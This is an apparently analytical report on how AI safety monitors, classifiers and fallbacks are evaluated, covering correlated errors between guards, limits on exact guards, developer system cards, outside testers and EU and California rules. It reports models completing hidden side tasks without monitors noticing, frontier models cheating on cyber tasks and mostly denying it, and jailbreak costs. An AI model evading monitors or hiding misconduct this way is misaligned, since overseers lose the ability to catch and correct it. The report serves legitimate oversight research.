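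Testers should therefore rerun the tests whenever an auxiliary model, prompt or threshold changes. Even a small edit can have a large effect, as OpenAI's faulty prompt for the Codex reviewer showed in July 2026. A newer model isn't necessarily a better monitor. In Yang's main test, Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 of 560 dangerous actions, while the older Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 in a later run. Sonnet 4.6 raised 76 false alarms on 379 permitted actions, compared with four for Sonnet 5. But Sonnet 4.6 had raised only six in an earlier run, so the test conditions probably explain much of the difference in false alarms.

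When the frontier model changes, its monitors also need to be retested, even if they haven't changed. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) used System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to derive a requirement that safeguards match the deployed model's capabilities. If the model outgrows its safeguards, the system must detect the mismatch and either upgrade the safeguards or restrict the model.

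Live traffic can reveal problems that no tester thought of, and good benchmark results often don't carry over to it. But failures are rare in a random sample. If 0.1% of requests are harmful and 4% of those get through, a million requests produce 40 failures, and a random sample of 10,000 will probably contain none. Reviewers can find more by reading a larger share of suspicious traffic, such as requests that scored just below a threshold, and weighting the results. If they read one in ten of those and one in 1,000 of the rest, each failure counts as ten in the first group and 1,000 in the second, so a single failure among ordinary-looking requests can change the estimate a lot.

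*CorrectGuard* (2026) instead estimates, without any human labels, how often a guard is right. This is much cheaper, but a consistent error in the estimates would bias the overall rate, so a developer would still need some human review to check the estimates.

### Errors that models share

The leakage formula uses the probability that all the monitors miss together. Multiplying their separate miss rates would assume that their errors are independent. Engineers distrusted that assumption before language models existed. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separately written programs for the same task failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. It also cites a study of code written by twelve language models, in which a majority vote of five programs achieved less than half the reliability gain that independent errors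 would have allowed.

For two checkers with error rates p₁ and p₂, the rate at which both are wrong is:

both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two checkers' errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives the example of two checkers that are wrong 10% and 5% of the time. Both are wrong in 0.5% of cases if their errors are independent, but in 5% if the weaker checker also makes all of the better one's errors.

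The researchers had 15 open models judge the same true and false claims, using probes on the models' activations as well as their written answers. With one type of probe, the average correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. In the example above, that difference would reduce shared errors from 2.9% to 2.2%. Cutting the first checker's error rate from 10% to 5% would reduce them to 2.0%, even with the correlation at 0.36. In the study, using different families made little difference to shared errors. With this probe, both models accepted 9.8% of false claims when the models were from the same family and 8.9% when they were from different families. With another probe, the figures were 8.4% and 8.9%. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a developer would do better to measure specific pairs than to choose by family.

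With three or more monitors, the correlations between pairs don't determine how many harmful requests get past all of them. Suppose three monitors each miss 50 of 100 harmful requests, and each pair has 25 misses in common. All three might miss the same 25 requests, which would then get through, or each request might be caught by at least one monitor, in which case none would get through.

Josef Chen's *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) proved this point in general and measured its effect. All 67 models tested were wrong on 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%, while a statistical model fitted to the errors of every pair predicted only 2.3%. No router or vote could have been right on those 17 problems, because it could only choose among wrong answers. For guards, the equivalent is a harmful request that none of them flags. Seventeen cases are few, but even the lower end of the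 95% confidence interval (3.0% to 8.1%) is above the prediction. Chen still found that a varied group of models did better than repeated use of one model of similar quality.

Two monitors can make the same errors without working the same way, because some cases are hard for any monitor. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack twice on a model with no safeguards and compared which harmful requests succeeded. The correlation between the runs was 0.62, and no pair of safeguards had a clearly higher correlation. Testers need this kind of baseline before they attribute two safeguards' shared failures to similar design.

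Developers can find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, so two models that do this on the same pair share an error. The method can't detect a shared error when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. It found between 5% and 78% of shared errors, depending on the models and how the researchers interpreted the models' judgments.

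### What no guard can do exactly

Better engineering can lower these error rates, but for some policies it can't bring them to zero. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) proved this in November in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*. They treat a policy as a set of forbidden outputs and call a guard exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. If a model can produce any finite text, an exact guard must judge every possible text correctly, so it can exist only if there is an algorithm that decides whether any given text breaks the policy.

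For some clearly defined policies, no guard can judge every output correctly. A policy might ban programs that would ever delete a certain file, for example. Someone could write a program that runs a long calculation and deletes the file only if the calculation finishes. To judge all such programs correctly, a guard would have to determine whether any given calculation will finish, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this in every case. Under such a policy, every guard misjudges infinitely many outputs, and a guard that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many permitted outputs.

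The theorem doesn't set a minimum error rate for a guard in practice, because the texts the guard misjudges may almost never occur. It also doesn't apply to a model with a fixed limit on output length, for which an exact guard exists in principle, although possibly nobody knows how to build one. A monitor can also be exact if the policy forbids particular actions and the monitor can see and stop each one. For example, it can block a program's attempt to delete a file without having to predict that attempt. This doesn't help when the text itself is harmful, as with instructions for a weapon.

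Amer and colleagues recommend expressing a rule about the meaning or effects of text as a tolerated error rate for a specified use and attacker. An end-to-end test can check whether a system meets that kind of requirement, but no finite test can confirm that the system will never produce harmful text.

Other failures are impossible to see in a single run. One example is a system in which one customer's private data affects another customer's answers. The answer may look normal, and only a second run with different private data would reveal the leak. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, calculated the best accuracy that any monitor can reach from one run, averaged over good and bad systems:

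best accuracy = ½ + ½ × D

D is 0 when the two kinds of system produce identical records and 1 when their records never overlap. Language models did much worse than this limit. When D was 1, a 20-line program was right every time, while nine language models averaged 60.9% accuracy. Telling the models what to check closed 61% of the shortfall. Much of the problem was therefore that they didn't know what to look for.

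### Where assurance should rest

Developers and researchers disagree about which part of a system the case for its safety should mainly rely on. One answer is the headline model, because if it never gives harmful answers, none can get through, however poor its monitors are. Zhang and colleagues' results give this view mixed support. When requests were disguised, more of the refusals came from the models than from a text guard, but the same guard blocked all 100 plainly written requests. An aligned headline model also doesn't ensure that a fallback answering in its place is safe, and developers can't yet be sure that a model is aligned.

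Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* starts from that uncertainty. It argues that anyone is unlikely to understand misalignment well enough soon to predict whether a training method will work. It therefore proposes about half a dozen imperfect but largely independent ways to catch a misaligned model, including examining its internals, testing it adversarially and monitoring it after release. If one gives a warning, the developer finds the cause, goes back to an earlier stage of training and tries again.

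The essay acknowledges that repeated attempts can select for a model that evades the checks. If a check misses 10% of dangerous models and a developer tries ten dangerous versions in a row, there is a 65% chance that at least one passes. Six independent checks would make this extremely unlikely, but six checks with the same blind spot would hardly help. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) likewise argues that the value of layers depends on whether they fail in the same circumstances. The evidence on shared errors is a good reason to doubt any safety case that multiplies miss rates, but layers are still worth keeping because a second layer helps whenever it catches something the first one misses.

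The third approach relies on fixed rules outside any model. The Next Web's *Aligning the model was never going to govern it*, an opinion article, bases its argument on a 1972 study for the US Air Force, which required a component that controls access to be tamperproof, to check every request and to be small enough to verify completely. A language model meets none of these conditions. The article proposes a small program that compares each action with a written policy and the agent's permissions, and keeps a log. It cites CaMeL, a research system from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, as a design that stays secure even if the model inside it is vulnerable.

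Fixed rules can give guarantees, but only about actions that someone can name in advance. They can't determine whether an essay is misleading or whether a user wanted a particular old file deleted. Zhu and colleagues also found that agents could sometimes reach a forbidden operation through a permitted tool, so a rule may block fewer routes than its author thinks.

For actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting a live database, developers should prioritize fixed rules, because their guarantees don't depend on any model's judgment. Fixed rules can't give the same guarantees against harmful text, so developers have to rely on the models that write the answers and the monitors that check them. The removal tests can show how much each contributes. A developer who relies on several monitors should publish how often they all miss the same problem, since this can't be worked out from their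 separate miss rates.

### What thorough testing costs

The number of configurations doubles with each safeguard that can be on or off, so nine safeguards have 512 combinations. Zhu and colleagues compared settings one mechanism at a time, and this still took 2,500 trials, more than 2.2 billion tokens and 589 hours of agent time. At the same number of tokens per trial, running every combination once on each of their 23 tasks in each of six agents would take about 62 billion tokens. Testing the full system, then removing each safeguard and each pair of safeguards, takes only 46 configurations, but it can miss problems that appear only when three safeguards are missing or interact.

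Measuring rare failures requires large samples. If 1,000 harmful requests produce no failures, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. Confirming a rate below 0.01% would take about 30,000 requests with no failures, for each kind of harm and each configuration. Testers can look for failures in the most difficult cases instead, but the failure rate they find will be a poor estimate of the rate in ordinary use.

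Results also go out of date. Ulurmak and Kurban call for evaluations tied to fixed versions, but a developer may change a classifier several times before an outside team finishes testing the first version. Checking a new monitor on stored cases takes little compute, because the frontier model doesn't have to run again. Replaying stored cases is much less reliable for testing a new summarizer or action classifier, since an agent that receives a different summary or verdict will probably act differently afterward.

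## What developers, evaluators and regulators assess today

Testing every configuration would be too expensive, so developers test a few, mostly the frontier model by itself, and publish those results. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) sums up a safety evaluation as the question "Given a specific input, did the model do the right thing?" That wording suits a single model better than a whole system.

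### Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1

In its September 2026 card for these two products, Anthropic states which configuration each section tests. Most results are for Mythos 5.1, the version with fewer safeguards. Commentators have also started referring to Mythos by default. Mowshowitz (2026), reviewing the next card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, refers to Fable only where the difference matters.

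Anthropic measured hacking ability on Mythos 5.1 with all safeguards off. It did not publish hacking results for Fable 5.1, because the classifiers fired consistently in these tests and Claude Opus 4.8 then did the work, so Fable's scores nearly matched those of Opus 4.8. Those scores fairly describe what most people would get, but anyone who got past the classifiers would have the abilities measured in Mythos. Judging the risk therefore requires the figures for both Mythos and Opus 4.8.

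The card also reports separate results for the cybersecurity classifiers, which reached the maximum score on a test of recall across several categories of harmful request. The test measured recall on all the harmful requests, not only those the model answered, and a maximum score can't show how much room for error is left.

To measure false alarms, Anthropic sampled cybersecurity traffic from two older models and had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1 blocked far fewer of these than Fable 5, but more than Claude Opus 5. Anthropic used its monitoring probes to find material for another test, on searching for software vulnerabilities. That test leaves out any requests the probes miss, so it probably overstates the performance of classifiers that miss similar requests.

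Anthropic reran its standard behavioural audit on Fable 5.1 with the classifiers and fallback switched on. The rerun was broader than the comparable audit of Fable 5 in June, which looked only at misuse. It covered about 720 investigations, compared with about 4,100 in the main audit, and Anthropic published a subset of the results. Fallback made behaviour slightly worse on several measures because the fallback model was less aligned. That model was also less able to give dangerous help, so a worse score doesn't necessarily mean more harm.

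LinuxArena tests output monitors less directly, by measuring how often a model completes a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. Against a monitor based on Opus 4.8, Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 22% of runs without extended reasoning and 13.9% with it. An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, had succeeded in 15% of runs in both settings against a monitor based on Opus 4.6. Each rate depends on both the agent and the monitor. Anthropic had strengthened the monitor between the two tests, so the newer model was better at hiding its side task even though the rates were similar.

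Anthropic also tested Mythos 5.1 as a judge of other models' misconduct. It was about 0.1 points out of ten more lenient when told that Claude had written the transcript. This bias is small but matters a little for the card itself. In ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark, the model under test also judged whether its own exploits had used the intended vulnerability.

The card has no section on how accurate the reward models or summarizers are, but it has sections on whether the headline model noticed graders during training and whether it cheated them.

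Monitors play a larger part in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August with some passages redacted. One of its eight main claims is that catastrophic harm from certain kinds of misalignment would probably be mitigated, and an appendix describes and evaluates the company's internal monitoring and blocking. Anthropic also raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. When a safety case depends on monitors, errors in evaluating them carry over into the overall risk estimate.

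### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI describes more safeguards than it publishes results for. Its account of GPT-6 Astra lists the model's own refusals, safety classifiers, activation classifiers and offline detection. OpenAI reports that Astra itself refused 91.5% of requests in cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The classifiers matter most for the other 8.5%, but OpenAI does not report what share of those requests they catch.

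OpenAI's 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini reported the overall recall of a monitor for biological and chemical threats, which caught 98.7% of 309 conversations that human testers had flagged as unsafe. The company cautioned that the test didn't account for users who change tactics after being blocked.

OpenAI tests some models that serve as fallbacks. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers three models, including Sol and Luna. Codex may offer Luna when a request to the main model needs extra checks. OpenAI treated all three models as highly capable in cybersecurity and biology, and adapted the safeguards to each one. Switching models can therefore change the safeguards, and separate results for Sol and Luna don't show what happens when a conversation moves from one to the other.

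OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes a similar division of labour. Sandboxes contain models during research, close monitoring begins when employees start using them, and further protections apply when the public gets access. The document helps show where auxiliary models sit, but not how often each one fails.

Google's main policy, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), defines the capability levels at which a model could pose severe risks "without additional mitigations". Elsewhere, Google describes filters outside the model and instructions that the system adds under certain conditions, and reports that it attacks both models and finished products in its own tests. The clearest error rates for a Google safeguard come from a research paper on Gemini probes by Kramár and colleagues.

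Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) is a weaker guide to current practice than the Anthropic and OpenAI documents because it dates from February and Google has since released Gemini 4. After Google published the Gemini 2.5 Pro card in 2025, a critic quoted by Fortune objected that the company gave no results for versions fine-tuned for coding or cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the original model. The same objection applies to guard models and monitors, since developers often make those by fine-tuning too.

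The table compares what the three companies have published about each component. "None known" means that no public result has come to light.

| Component | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Router or fallback | Described, and included in a smaller alignment audit | Described, with separate results for some fallback models | None known |
| Input screens | Recall and block rates for cybersecurity | Described | Error rates for probes in a research paper |
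| Output monitors | Tested against an agent that hides its actions | Described, with recall for a biology monitor in 2025 | None known |
| Reward models | Headline model's behaviour towards graders, but no known accuracy figure | Described after the GPT-4o incident, with no known accuracy figure | None known |
| Summarizers | Described | Tested for prohibited content in 2024 and 2025 | None known |

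A company may have run a test without publishing the result. Anthropic, for example, compares its classifiers' false positive rates across categories but doesn't publish them. OpenAI trained its GPT-5 router on measured correctness, so it almost certainly has some unpublished record of how often the router chose well. Outsiders can't tell whether companies have measured how often their summarizers leave out an important step. A company that has measured this only needs to publish the result, but one that hasn't would first have to run the test to find out.

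### Outside testers

Independent evaluators usually reach a closed model through its developer's API, so they test whatever safeguards the developer has attached there. The product most people use differs slightly, because an app may add a system prompt and use a fallback where the API would return an error.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (December 1, 2026) combines the share of harmful requests refused and the share of harmless ones answered into an index that gives more weight to refusals. It tests closed models through the developers' own services and open models on its own computers without any safety classifiers, on the reasoning that a motivated attacker can download an open model and leave the classifiers out. That makes sense for estimating misuse, but a company that runs an open model with a good safety classifier would get a safer product than the score suggests.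 The index also leaves out sycophancy, bias and manipulation for now, so it wouldn't detect most of the problems a flawed reward model causes.

Repeated tests can reveal changes in a safeguard that a launch document can't. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes 542 biology prompts, including some that a model should answer and others that it should refuse for ordinary users. Between October 29 and November 5, 2026, the share of acceptable questions that Claude Opus 5.5 answered rose from 37.3% to 56.7%, while its refusal rate on hazardous questions stayed near 99%. Over about a month, Grok 4.7's refusal rate on hazardous questions fell from 88.5% to about 80%.

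SecureBio could trace both changes to the developers' safeguards because they came from differences in how often the API blocked requests, not in how the model replied. It had seen the same thing with Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose refusal rate on hazardous questions rose from 46% to 74% between runs. In the first run the model itself refused the questions, while in the second nearly all the refusals were API blocks, which suggests a new or stricter classifier. The model's name alone gave users no reason to expect any of these changes.

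SecureBio's results show that Opus 5.5 became more helpful without refusing noticeably fewer hazardous questions. They count both harmless questions refused and hazardous questions answered, unlike Anthropic's August figures for Fable 5's biology classifier. The results cover only direct questions, and a relaxed classifier might still be easier to trick.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, July 2026) estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Breaking the safeguards of Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300 each, while those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. A dollar figure is easier to interpret than a refusal rate because attackers can keep trying until they run out of money.

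It is hard to tell what Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* tests, because the company's main page lists 78 reports by model name without specifying which classifiers or fallbacks were active. In its tests of whether safeguards stop models from helping with chemical weapons, a single attempt succeeded 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% against Gemini 4 Neon. A customer can use those numbers to compare the two products but can't tell whether the difference came from the models or the classifiers and fallbacks around them. In a public competition in November, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts on 26 models, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. About a quarter of the participants broke at least one model.

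### Government testers

The UK AI Security Institute has written the most direct guidance on testing safeguards. Under its principles for evaluating safeguards against misuse, published in early 2025, a developer should define what its safeguards must prevent, describe them all, gather evidence that they work, plan how to reassess them after release, and justify why all this is enough. The principles apply to the whole set of protections around a model, so they suit a product better than most benchmarks do. They are voluntary and cover only misuse, so they don't apply to, for example, a summarizer that drops a user's instruction.

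The institute also tests whether models themselves misbehave. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five frontier models in one set of cyber tasks cheated, and that most didn't admit it when asked. These results are about the frontier models, and they are a good reason to want figures for the monitors that are supposed to catch cheating.

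In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation has tested finished products. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the centre had found two unknown vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent. Combined, they let an attacker take over the agent's session about half the time, and OpenAI fixed them within a business day. A test of the model alone would not have revealed either flaw. Anthropic has given the centre and its British counterpart versions of its models with different levels of protection, from no safeguards to the full set, which lets them work out what each layer adds.

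In August, the White House announced the current US framework for evaluating the capabilities of frontier AI but decided not to release it, according to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). The public therefore doesn't know whether it covers anything besides the main model.

### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The EU AI Act regulates models and systems separately. A model becomes part of a system when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. The strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Their developers must evaluate them, test them against attackers, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A probe or small guard model falls far below that threshold, so its developer normally has no such duties for it. Duties for systems depend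 mostly on what people use them for, so a tool for screening job applicants faces much heavier requirements than an ordinary chatbot.

These two sets of duties could easily both leave out a router or a classifier. The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers some of what they miss. The chapter applies to models with systemic risk, but developers following it should also consider the surrounding system and software, as far as they can reasonably foresee them, because these affect how well safeguards work. It lists filters on a model's inputs and outputs among those safeguards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the code. Signing is voluntary, and a developer can show in other ways that it complies with the AI Act.

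Under the code, a developer sends the European Commission's AI Office a report on each covered model, explaining why the model's risks are acceptable and what would make that reasoning fail. The developer must update the report if it has good grounds to think the reasoning no longer holds. The code's examples of such grounds include a material change in how the model fits into a system. If the developer makes that change deliberately, it must update the report before releasing it. Even without such grounds, it generally has to update the reports on its most capable models every six months.

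Whether changing a classifier triggers a new assessment depends on how much the safety argument relied on it. Anthropic's argument for selling Fable to the public relies heavily on its biology classifiers, so removing them would clearly require a new assessment, but retuning one to allow questions about lab results might not. The developer decides first, and the AI Office may learn of a small change only months later. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers give developers a reason not to be too lenient when deciding whether a change needs a new assessment.

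### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, is narrower. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and a report whenever they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one.

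A new router or classifier doesn't change the frontier model's weights, so it probably doesn't count as a substantial modification. The law requires each large developer to explain in its framework how it decides when a modification is big enough to require a new report, which gives developers considerable discretion. But they must publish material changes to the framework within 30 days and may not make materially misleading statements about following it. A company that promised a particular classifier and then quietly removed it could therefore break the law.

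The table shows how each set of rules would probably apply to four kinds of change. Neither the EU code nor the California law names these cases, so the entries are interpretations.

| Change | EU code of practice | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a classifier that the safety argument relies on | Updated report before the change | Notice if it materially changes the published framework |
| Minor retuning of a classifier | Next regular update | None |
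| Sending more requests to a different existing model | Updated report if it undermines the safety argument | None, unless that model is itself new or substantially modified |
| Releasing a new headline model | New report | New public report |

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. One such incident is when a model, outside a test, deceives its developer to subvert monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This provision is the closest the law comes to addressing auxiliary models directly. Ordinary false negatives, however frequent, don't qualify by themselves.

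### Why developers disclose little

Developers' strongest reason for secrecy is that attackers can learn from published details. Anthropic used this argument for its hidden safeguard on AI development. SB 53 reflects a version of it by letting companies redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Companies have to explain the redactions as far as those concerns allow and keep the unredacted text for five years.

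The argument for withholding details about a classifier is much stronger for some details than for others. The wording of its rules could help someone write a request that slips past it, and its recall by topic might direct attackers to the topics where it is weakest. Attackers would learn little from its overall recall and false positive rate that they couldn't learn by testing it themselves. Gray Swan already makes a similar distinction by keeping its test questions private and publishing the scores.

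The other reason is that versions change too quickly for a published figure to stay accurate. SecureBio keeps measuring and dates each result, and its set of 542 prompts is small enough to rerun regularly. The companies already revise their documents after release. In September, OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's scores on a health benchmark, which had come from a misconfigured test, and added results for two smaller models. When Anthropic replaced the hidden safeguard in Fable 5, it rewrote the card's description of the safeguard and deleted a footnote about the alignment of models with the earlier version. The companies could add dated error rates to the same change logs.

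FAR.AI proposes a minimum standard for safeguards, made up entirely of defences that developers already use. A company could meet part of it without inventing new defences or revealing much about how its own classifiers work. When a classifier changes between cards, customers could also check it against the shared minimum.

Neither reason for secrecy explains the silence about summarizers well. Knowing how often summaries omit important reasoning steps would help programmers decide how far to trust the summaries, and it is hard to see how an attacker could use that figure.
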